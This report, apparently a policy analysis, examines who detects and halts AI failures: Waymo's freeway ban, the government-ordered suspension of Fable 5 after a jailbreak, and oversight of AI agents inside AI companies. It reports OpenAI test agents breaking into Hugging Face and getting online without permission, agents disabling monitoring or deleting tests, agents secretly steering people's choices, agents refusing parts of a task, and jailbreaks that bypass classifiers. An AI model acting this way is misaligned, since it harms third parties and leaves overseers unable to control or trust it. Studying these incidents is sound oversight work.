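Most of the rules that states introduced in 2026 concern emergencies and dangerous driving, and they barely cover the remote staff. A California law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July to provide a telephone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Such a line would have spared dispatchers the 53-minute call. But the person who answers also needs a way to move the car, and during the blackout both the telephone line and the agents were overloaded.

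Texas introduced licensing and emergency-response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. In March, the office announced that he was preparing a bill on where remote staff may work, their qualifications, transmission delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

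California's Department of Motor Vehicles used a more direct power on 11 November, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that several cars had entered an active construction closure and that another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Within a week Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

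The restriction left Waymo's service running on ordinary streets, with more than half a million rides a week. If Waymo is right that its cars have 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, a complete ban would probably have led to some passengers being injured in ordinary taxis. But the figure is the company's own, and a crash rate does not include the harm from a delayed ambulance.

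The department also set a condition for lifting the restriction, something most of the AI laws in Perez's survey lack. Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A similar restriction in May had led to software changes and a gradual return to freeways from late July, but the department found that cars still drove into construction zones. On 20 November Waymo announced another recall, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the repair is a software update, so the cars can stay in service on other roads.

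## The government-ordered withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Like California's freeway ban on Waymo, the order as written restricted only part of a service, but within five hours nobody could use either model.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. According to Perez, the classifiers diverted requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that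 it set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that anyone who slipped past them would usually reach only harmless material.

### Amazon's warning

Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and was among the first to receive an earlier version of Mythos. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service.

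Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading companies' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. At least five other companies had also called by Friday morning.

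Jassy reached a cabinet member in a day, while the programmers who complained about Claude Code that spring waited weeks for an explanation. His quick access was probably due as much to Amazon's position as to its researchers' findings. Amazon had no obvious commercial reason to want the model withdrawn, and Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected that result.

Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic. A couple of weeks earlier, they had threatened it with export controls because a foreign telecommunications company that they linked to China had access to Mythos. Anthropic revoked the access. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Amazon's call may therefore have prompted the order without being the main reason for it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in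 charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026), which is not public.

### Two accounts of 12 June

| Eastern time | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials start hours of talks, urging Anthropic to withdraw the model | An administration official |
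| 1 pm | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic |
| 2.30 pm | The 90 minutes run out with both models still available | Follows from the 1 pm call |
| 5.21 pm | The written directive arrives | Anthropic |
| 8.50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | A copy of the page |
| 9.26 pm | Amazon's cloud service announces that it is revoking access | A copy of the notice |
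| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable | Axios |

The times of the two notices come from two pages on IsDown, a site that copies companies' status pages: *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). We assume that the site uses Universal Time.

The two sides disagree about what happened that morning. They could both be right about the length of the talks if officials spent hours asking for the withdrawal and then set a deadline at one o'clock. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came without any earlier sign that the government considered Fable a threat, which is hard to reconcile with a morning of requests to withdraw it.

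The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that the company refused to fix the fault or pull the model. In Axios's *They screwed us*, a source close to the company said that it did not refuse to resolve the issue. Anthropic may have been willing to discuss a repair but not a withdrawal. Anthropic also says that the government explicitly approved Fable's release, although another source close to the company said only that the government had not objected.

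The sharpest disagreement is about the jailbreak, which Sacks said made a cyber weapon operable. On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company's later account added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail the first statement had left out. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the older and less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

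Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 security executives and specialists asked officials to lift the restrictions. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better technical case, but Amazon's report remains unpublished and officials have not explained why they judged it more serious than Moussouris did.

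### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, which is called a "deemed export".

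Anthropic could restrict use by location, and already kept its most advanced models from countries the government regards as adversaries. But it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. The service could not distinguish a Canadian programmer in Chicago from her American colleague. Even a passport check would not have been enough, because permanent residents count as US persons. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* corrects a rumour that the order barred Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at Anthropic who has a green card.

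A quick check would not have solved the problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service has 10 million users in the United States, that the order covers 5 per cent of them, and that a check classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. The check would wrongly admit 5,000 of the 500,000 people the order covers and wrongly block 95,000 of the other 9.5 million. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in his letter, so turning the models off for everyone was the safe choice.

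The government may also have wanted the models taken offline for everyone. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, a US official says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the government intended the broad shutdown, and it was not just an accident of Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality. Officials probably wrote the order around nationality because export law gave them a claim to regulate foreigners' access, and they had no comparable law for withdrawing a product from Americans.

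The government first relaxed the order for a category of users that Anthropic could check. A second letter, on 26 June, let named "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A supplier knows which organisation holds an account, and the organisation knows whom it employs. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase had cut off its staff in Hong Kong from Anthropic's models. Such distinctions are much harder to draw among hundreds of millions of individual users who have never had to prove who they are.

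### What stopped and what kept running

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8. According to heise online, some companies told Bloomberg that they could still use a Mythos preview older than Mythos 5, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. The order also left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 available, and both could find the flaws in Amazon's report.

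Anthropic could not complete the shutdown alone because other companies also sold access to the models. It asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for all users in all regions, and Amazon's notice appeared 36 minutes after Anthropic's. Amazon, which had helped prompt the order, therefore also carried out part of it. Google and Microsoft also offered Fable, but the public record does not show how long they took to disable it.

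The web-hosting company Netlify passes its customers' requests to various AI models. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) reproduces Netlify's notice from 4.25 on Saturday morning that requests to Fable were failing. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on Monday, more than two weeks before the model came back. As with the Bedrock repair in 2025, the status page would have misled customers who trusted it.

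Little is known about how the shutdown affected work in progress. Anthropic called it abrupt and apologised, but has not published an account of how it treated conversations and automated tasks that were under way. A program that depended on Fable overnight would have received errors unless its owner had arranged a fallback, for which Opus 4.8 was an obvious choice. According to a status log kept by IsDown, Opus 4.8 began producing more errors at 10.03 pm, possibly because displaced users had switched to it. However, its errors had also increased earlier in the week, so the timing is weak evidence of this.

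Managers at Anthropic were told to prepare customers for a disruption, but the reasons they heard kept changing. longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026) excerpts a New York Times report based partly on staff chats. Workers first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access, and later that the models had a serious vulnerability. One asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Six days later, most of the roughly 3,000 employees still had few answers. Anthropic has not said who disabled the models or how.

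The order also applied to foreign nationals on the company's staff who were not permanent residents. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein warned at the time that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats staff who handle the model's weights as the clearest case for export control. An engineer on a work visa might have been able to switch Fable off that night, but on a strict reading of the order she would have needed a licence to open it again and test a repair. The letter of 26 June exempted foreign staff for Mythos 5 but did not address Fable 5, so for four days they apparently had permission to use only Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It is not public how many people this affected or whether the company had to change its on-call rotas.

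### Eighteen days to agree on a restart

Users lost access less than five hours after the letter arrived. The government took until 30 June to withdraw the controls, roughly 90 times as long.

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Press reports suggested that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible with any current model.

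Anthropic's engineers at first wanted to show that they had already solved the problem, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA judged their changes inadequate and asked for more. The heads of several agencies then approved the changes one by one. Lutnick had not needed the agencies' agreement to stop the models. Kessler told Congress that such a letter does not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

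| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Both models go offline for everyone |
| 26 June | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies may use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services |
| After 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms |

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. This does not make the model impossible to jailbreak, and the classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests that come up in ordinary programming. The government's objection therefore changed the product for people who had never tried to misuse it, much as the fintech team's filter withheld correct opening hours along with wrong ones.

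According to Frenkel and Swanson's account of Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for these and later models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and computing power for testing them. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Changed circumstances could cover almost anything, so the restart left Anthropic with little assurance that its models would stay available.

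Part of the delay arose because there was no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. Officials who believed the technique made a cyber weapon operable would have scored it differently, but the disagreement would have been about specific criteria.

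### How much control the government had

The episode is strong evidence that a government can get a leading AI model withdrawn within hours, even one available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same evening. The company's faulty chatbot updates had all taken longer to end, even those it was trying to fix.

Officials depended on Anthropic's staff, systems and suppliers for every practical step. According to Anthropic's account of the call, the 90-minute deadline passed with the models still online. They went offline only after a written order that carried penalties. If Anthropic had still refused, the government could have prosecuted it, but Fable would presumably have kept answering requests in the meantime. Officials might then have turned to Amazon and the other firms that own the computers the models run on, though no public account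 describes such a plan.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the order, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse where inspectors can count the stock. Fable had something close to a chokepoint, because it ran only on computers that Anthropic and a few large suppliers controlled. The objection is much stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the government could not recall the copies by sending the developer a letter.

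### An emergency order without a settled process

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about exports that might serve foreign military intelligence.

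It is doubtful that either power covers the use of a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the model's weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

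The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes the opposing case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always reached intangible technology and are meant for things like a model with both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the authority plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained what someone needs to build a cyberattack. That would better justify blocking those answers than blocking all foreign use.

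Anthropic said in its statement that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But such a process takes time. If officials sincerely believed that attackers could use Fable that weekend, a hearing the following Wednesday would have been too late. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied". Officials had no ready alternative under the laws on stopping AI systems.

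This argument is stronger for the first night than for the eighteen days that followed, because an official can order an immediate stop and still give written reasons and evidence soon afterwards. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when it shut the models down. Written reasons would also have helped outsiders judge whether the order was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company earlier in the year for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Officials said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated, and that other companies' models were less dangerous than Mythos.

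The order also influenced companies that were not subject to it. OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although the executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary arrangement for sharing new models. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the arrangement. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Lutnick in September whether he trusted Amodei, he replied, "They've done what we asked". By then the administration had reportedly settled the details of the arrangement, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration declined to publish them.

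## AI agents at work inside AI companies

AI agents now do some of the work of changing and repairing deployed AI systems. By 2026, agents were writing most of Anthropic's code, and Google's agents were answering alerts and repairing some live services without human approval. People at these companies still choose which actions need approval and can stop an agent if they notice trouble in time, but they review very little of what the agents do.

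### How much of the work agents do

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Apollo Research, which tests the software that AI companies use to monitor agents, examines separately who does the work, who reviews it and who makes the decisions. Companies have delegated doing the work further than reviewing it or making decisions. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In August it led 26 per cent of the company's research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task after a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic found no kind of work that Claude did entirely alone. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday.

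These figures measure labour better than they measure control. An engineer loses little control by not typing a change if they still ask for it, understand it and decide whether to release it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people usually decided what to do and Claude usually decided how to do it. In one of Anthropic's research projects, however, agents designed every experiment, and people contributed little beyond the general direction.

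METR had access to internal data and staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that AI was mainly helping researchers work faster and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

### Which repairs need approval at Google

Google has described how its agents work on live services. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, follows an alert through several programs. One program has about two minutes to collect logs, recent changes and similar incidents, and cannot change anything. An agent called AI Operator then tests possible causes and picks a repair, such as moving traffic away from a group of servers.

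AI Operator cannot carry out a repair itself. A separate control program first does a trial run, checks that the repair concerns an open incident, and looks for other actions that might conflict with it. If the repair goes ahead, AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears and investigates again if it doesn't. When it cannot find the cause, it passes the incident to an engineer with a record of what it has tried.

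| Google's level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raises alerts | Investigate, decide and make the repair |
| 1 | Investigates and suggests a cause | Decide and make the repair |
| 2 | Prepares a repair and makes it once approved | Approve or refuse |
| 3 | Decides on and makes repairs in defined situations | Often get a notice; handle unfamiliar incidents |
| 4 | Manages whole incidents, including unfamiliar ones | Set the limits |

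AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and at level 3 for minor incidents. The control program can move a request from level 3 to level 2 if the risk looks unusually high, so the same repair might run unattended at a quiet time but wait for an engineer at peak traffic. The engineers who set the risk limits decide in advance when their on-call colleagues will be consulted.

Engineers can also use what Google calls a "Red Button" to pause everything the agents are doing, block new actions, or withdraw permission for level 3 repairs across all systems. The paper does not mention anyone using it in an emergency. The button also depends on software, which could fail as OpenAI's controls did in December 2024.

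Google tested an AI tool that suggests the likely cause of an incident, and found in randomised comparisons that it cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10 per cent. But an engineer using that tool still decided what to do. AI Operator has worked on thousands of incidents, but Google has not published how often it chose the right repair or how often engineers rejected its choice. A low rejection rate would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the agent chooses well or that engineers have stopped checking.

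Other teams have moved more slowly. In The Prodcast's *The One with Denia del Cid*, del Cid, a Google engineer, says her team first built tools that only present information. The team checks the tools' results against labels that engineers assigned by hand, and has only recently begun to explore automating some of the work.

Faster coding also makes rollbacks riskier. If agents have added 30 changes since the last version that worked, returning to that version removes all 30, perhaps including a security fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend using switches that turn off individual features and having AI quickly write corrections. Both require a person or program to first identify the faulty change, so engineers lose some of the advantage of a rollback, which they can do before they understand the problem.

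### Fifty transcripts a week

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Monitoring software checks transcripts, the records of what agents did, and flags about 100,000 a week as possibly harmful. Other software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people read roughly 50 of them.

Anthropic has not published the total number of transcripts, but Apollo estimates it from the flag rate, which is one or two per thousand. At two per thousand, 100,000 weekly flags would mean 50 million transcripts a week. At one per thousand, the total would be 100 million. People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million transcripts. The paper's summary gives the share as less than 0.01 per cent, which is correct but at least a hundred times higher than this estimate. That limit also fits OpenAI, whose reports imply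 that people reviewed between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding records.

Anthropic published the number of agents and the flag rates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the 50 readings in its August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report on rud.is, also gives about 50 and identifies the readers as AI control researchers. Apollo's ratio covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and it is sound only if both Anthropic documents describe the same stream of transcripts.

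A rough calculation suggests that a transcript usually covers little work. If 30,000 agents work around the clock, they work about 5 million hours a week, an average of three to six minutes for each of the 50 to 100 million transcripts. Unless the two counts cover different agents, many transcripts must record short parts of a larger task, and a person who reads one may see only a fragment of a project.

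### Why the ratio does not measure oversight

Software selects the 50 transcripts that people read, so they are not a random sample. Suppose that 10 out of 100 million transcripts show an agent doing something dangerous. People who read a random half of the 100 million would find five on average. If the software passes on nine of the ten, people can find nine by reading only 50 transcripts, but if it discards all ten, they will find none. In both cases they read one in two million transcripts.

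Apollo proposes planting flaws on purpose and counting how many get past both the software and the people, which it considers a better measure. If the monitor flags 90 per cent of the planted flaws, the filter passes on 80 per cent of those, and readers recognise 90 per cent of what they receive, the company catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent. Airport security in the United States does this by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has run similar tests on monitoring software from Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published one that includes the human readers. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries or its human review.

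The paper also calls human reviewers the last line of defence when monitors fail. That claim is doubtful for the 50 readings, because people who see only what the software passes on can correct its false alarms but can't catch the cases it misses. The nurses at Michigan were in the same position with sepsis alerts.

Staff can catch some missed problems in other ways. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists informal monitoring by employees during ordinary work, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and reports from outside users. If an engineer notices that her agent has deleted a test instead of fixing the program, that does not count among the 50. But people working alongside agents miss things too. A Benzinga article on Webull describes a case in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed the refusals until a manual review three days later.

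There is a strong case for having software read transcripts first. At ten minutes per transcript, one person could read 240 in a 40-hour week. Anthropic would need more than 200,000 full-time readers to read 50 million in a week, and it had roughly 3,000 employees in June. Software can also act immediately, whereas Anthropic's human reviews mostly take place within a week. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for agents trying to break out of a test environment. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person.

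It is less certain how well automated review works. A monitor may have the same blind spots as the agents it watches, especially if both use similar models. Google tries to reduce shared errors by keeping the agent that writes code separate from the one that tests it. OpenAI's agents have started some jobs with monitoring disabled, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report refers to "simple ways to disable monitoring" at Anthropic.

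Apollo's warning about a flood of alerts is weaker. Apollo calculates that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, people who read 50 a week would need years to clear them. But Anthropic's monitors already flag 100,000 a week, and software removes nearly all of them before anyone reads them. Fifty is the number of cases that reach people each week, not the most they could read in an emergency, and Apollo concedes that a company could speed up.

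### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together show who knew what and when.

| Date | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
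| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting online without permission | The people who handled the July outage did not learn of the board or grasp its importance |
| 4–8 July | OpenAI's staff found that agents had caused an outage in an internal service | Rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face's software and staff detected the previous weekend's intrusion | Removed the intruder and published a notice |
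| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators connected the runs with Hugging Face | Notified Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through a combination of security signals, which it sorts with a language model. Staff closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. OpenAI (2026) credits the staff and their agents with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. But the staff had no access to the attacking agents, which were running at OpenAI, and still did not know on 16 July which model was responsible. The same agents were also attacking OpenAI's internal network from 13 to 19 July.

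OpenAI could have stopped the test runs at any time, but its security staff did not know they needed to. The company connected its tests to the activity on Hugging Face's servers nine days after agents first ran commands there and four days after the public notice. That notice described a swarm of agents apparently built with security-research software, and OpenAI was running hacking tests at the time. OpenAI attributes the discovery to the alert about its own systems, and its account does not mention anyone checking the tests after reading the notice.

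The warning in late May came almost eight weeks before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI's engineers had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they had not used it on these tests. The company believes the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident, so the comparison favors the software.

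OpenAI took even longer to understand why the agents had broken in. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had tried to solve hard tasks with misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An engineer who is still unsure by then no longer has to prove something is wrong before stopping a costly experiment.

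Another incident, which OpenAI reported in September, shows why a time limit may help. Monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The public details do not show whether the new rule applied. If it did, the run should have ended about two hours sooner. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to have software shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

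### Out of practice when the agents fail

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with such arrangements in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch a machine that rarely fails and take over when it does. Skills fade without use, so the operator may be least prepared when the work is hardest. Bainbridge also noted that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and warned that later operators would lack that experience.

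Google plans to have agents handle routine incidents and leave unfamiliar ones to engineers. The Red Button is meant for catastrophic outages, so pressing it would return the agents' work to people at the worst moment. In Allspaw's study of Etsy, engineers chose between explanations partly by remembering past incidents, so engineers who have handled fewer will have less experience to draw on.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the growth in software. They want engineers to design the limits on agents and judge their performance instead. But in *AI in SRE*, a shorter account of the same programme, two of those colleagues, Malesevic and Heiser, require every agent to have an automated or manual backup and want plans for what happens if the AI fails. A manual backup works only if somebody can still do the job, and neither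 account explains how engineers would stay in practice.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is suggestive but indirect. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people, and found both hope and concern about how AI was changing their work. In a 2026 passage that Apollo quotes, Anthropic warned that its teams might accept code changes "they don't fully understand". But the study of Claude Code sessions found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew their subject better. This gives people a reason to maintain their expertise, although the study does not show whether they do.

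Hugging Face's experience offers some support for keeping a different AI model as a backup. Staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the commercial models they tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without having to do the whole analysis by hand. The backup worked because it did not have the fault that had made the other models useless. Hugging Face now advises companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

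None of these findings shows how well engineers would manage without AI. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or giving them simulator practice. Google could similarly give engineers a simulated outage each year, with the AI tools turned off for half of them.

Loss of practice could also affect how companies evaluate their agents. Del Cid's team could check its tool because engineers had labelled the same incidents by hand. Google now asks engineers who have just dealt with an incident to accept, change or reject a suggested record of what they did, and uses their answers to evaluate its agents. If a tired engineer accepts a wrong suggestion, the error becomes part of the data Google uses for that evaluation.

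### Decisions that senior staff still make

Apollo considers decision-making the least delegated part of AI development. People still set the broad direction, and senior staff still make the major choices, such as whether to approve an expensive training run or deploy a model, much as the companies' frameworks prescribe. These choices are far less frequent than code changes, so people have a better chance of examining each one.

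Senior staff increasingly depend on AI agents for the evidence behind their decisions. Agents create test data and summarise the results of safety evaluations. An executive who knows only what the summary contains may leave the real authority with whoever prepared it. Apollo cites an Anthropic trial in which AI agents secretly promoted one option and people chose it 86 per cent of the time. The paper does not report how often people would have chosen that option anyway. If there were only two options, people choosing at random would pick it 50 per cent of the time.

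AI companies also face pressure to remove approvals because they are slow. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for people. In a ten-hour session with eight hours of waiting, making Claude twice as fast would save one hour, while halving the wait would save four. As agents get faster, the time people take to decide becomes a larger share of the total.

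*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* predicts that the delegation will soon be complete, citing companies' own expectations of 2027 or 2028. It argues for new reporting rules, and its evidence is much stronger on code and review than on major decisions. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that fully autonomous development of a successor is not inevitable. In a November 2026 filing to investors, the company said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but it has not specified which.

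## What the cases share and where they differ

Ten incidents, from Etsy's outage in 2014 to the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026, are documented well enough to compare. The times below start when the fault first affected anyone, unless the cell gives another starting point. The last column lists whoever a law, a company framework or an internal rule made responsible.

| Incident | Who noticed | Who could act | Who decided | First mitigation | Full repair or stop | Whom the rules named |
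|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etsy outage, 2014 | Engineers | The same engineers | The same engineers, by agreement | About 35 minutes | 69 minutes for the page, overnight for the code | Nobody, in the published account |
| Michigan's sepsis alerts, 2020 | Nurses | Staff with access to the alert settings | The hospital's committee on clinical AI | Three to four weeks after the first Covid patient | The same pause; no restart on record | The same committee |
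| OpenAI outage, 2024 | Automatic alerts | Engineers, partly locked out | Engineers | 11 minutes | 4 hours 22 minutes | Nobody, in the postmortem |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Some testers, then users | OpenAI's engineers | OpenAI; no name published | About 3 days | About 5 days | The chief executive, for severe risks |
| Grok, May 2025 | Users and a journalist | xAI staff who could edit the prompt | xAI; no name published | Within a day | The same step | Reviewers of prompt edits |
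| Grok, July 2025 | Users and xAI's staff | xAI's staff | xAI; no name published | 16 hours | Not published | The monitoring team promised in May |
| Waymo in the blackout, 2025 | Firefighters, dispatchers and Waymo's staff | Remote agents, roadside crews, firefighters | Waymo; no name published | 55 minutes after requests surged | Not published | State regulators |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Users | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic; no name published | 34 days to the first reversal | 47 days for all three changes | Senior executives, for new models |
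| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic and its cloud partners | The Commerce Secretary | Under 5 hours from the written order | The same step; 18 days to lift the order | The Commerce Department, for exports |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face; an OpenAI team saw an earlier sign | Each company, on its own systems | OpenAI, for the test runs; no name published | 2 to 5 days | At least 8 days | Unclear until OpenAI rewrote its rules |

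In seven of the ten incidents, people outside the organisation that ran the system were among the first to notice the problem. Most of them could only complain to someone with access. In six incidents, the public record does not identify the person or team that decided to stop or repair the system, which limits any conclusion about who makes these decisions.

At Michigan, the committee responsible for clinical AI paused the alerts itself. The Commerce Department acted in its own name over Fable, although its legal power to act was doubtful. In the other eight incidents, there is no public evidence that anyone named in a rule took the first useful action.

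The times are harder to interpret because some faults are much easier to recognise than others. The ten incidents are also not a representative sample, because each became known when a company, regulator, researcher or reporter wrote about it at length.

### Operators

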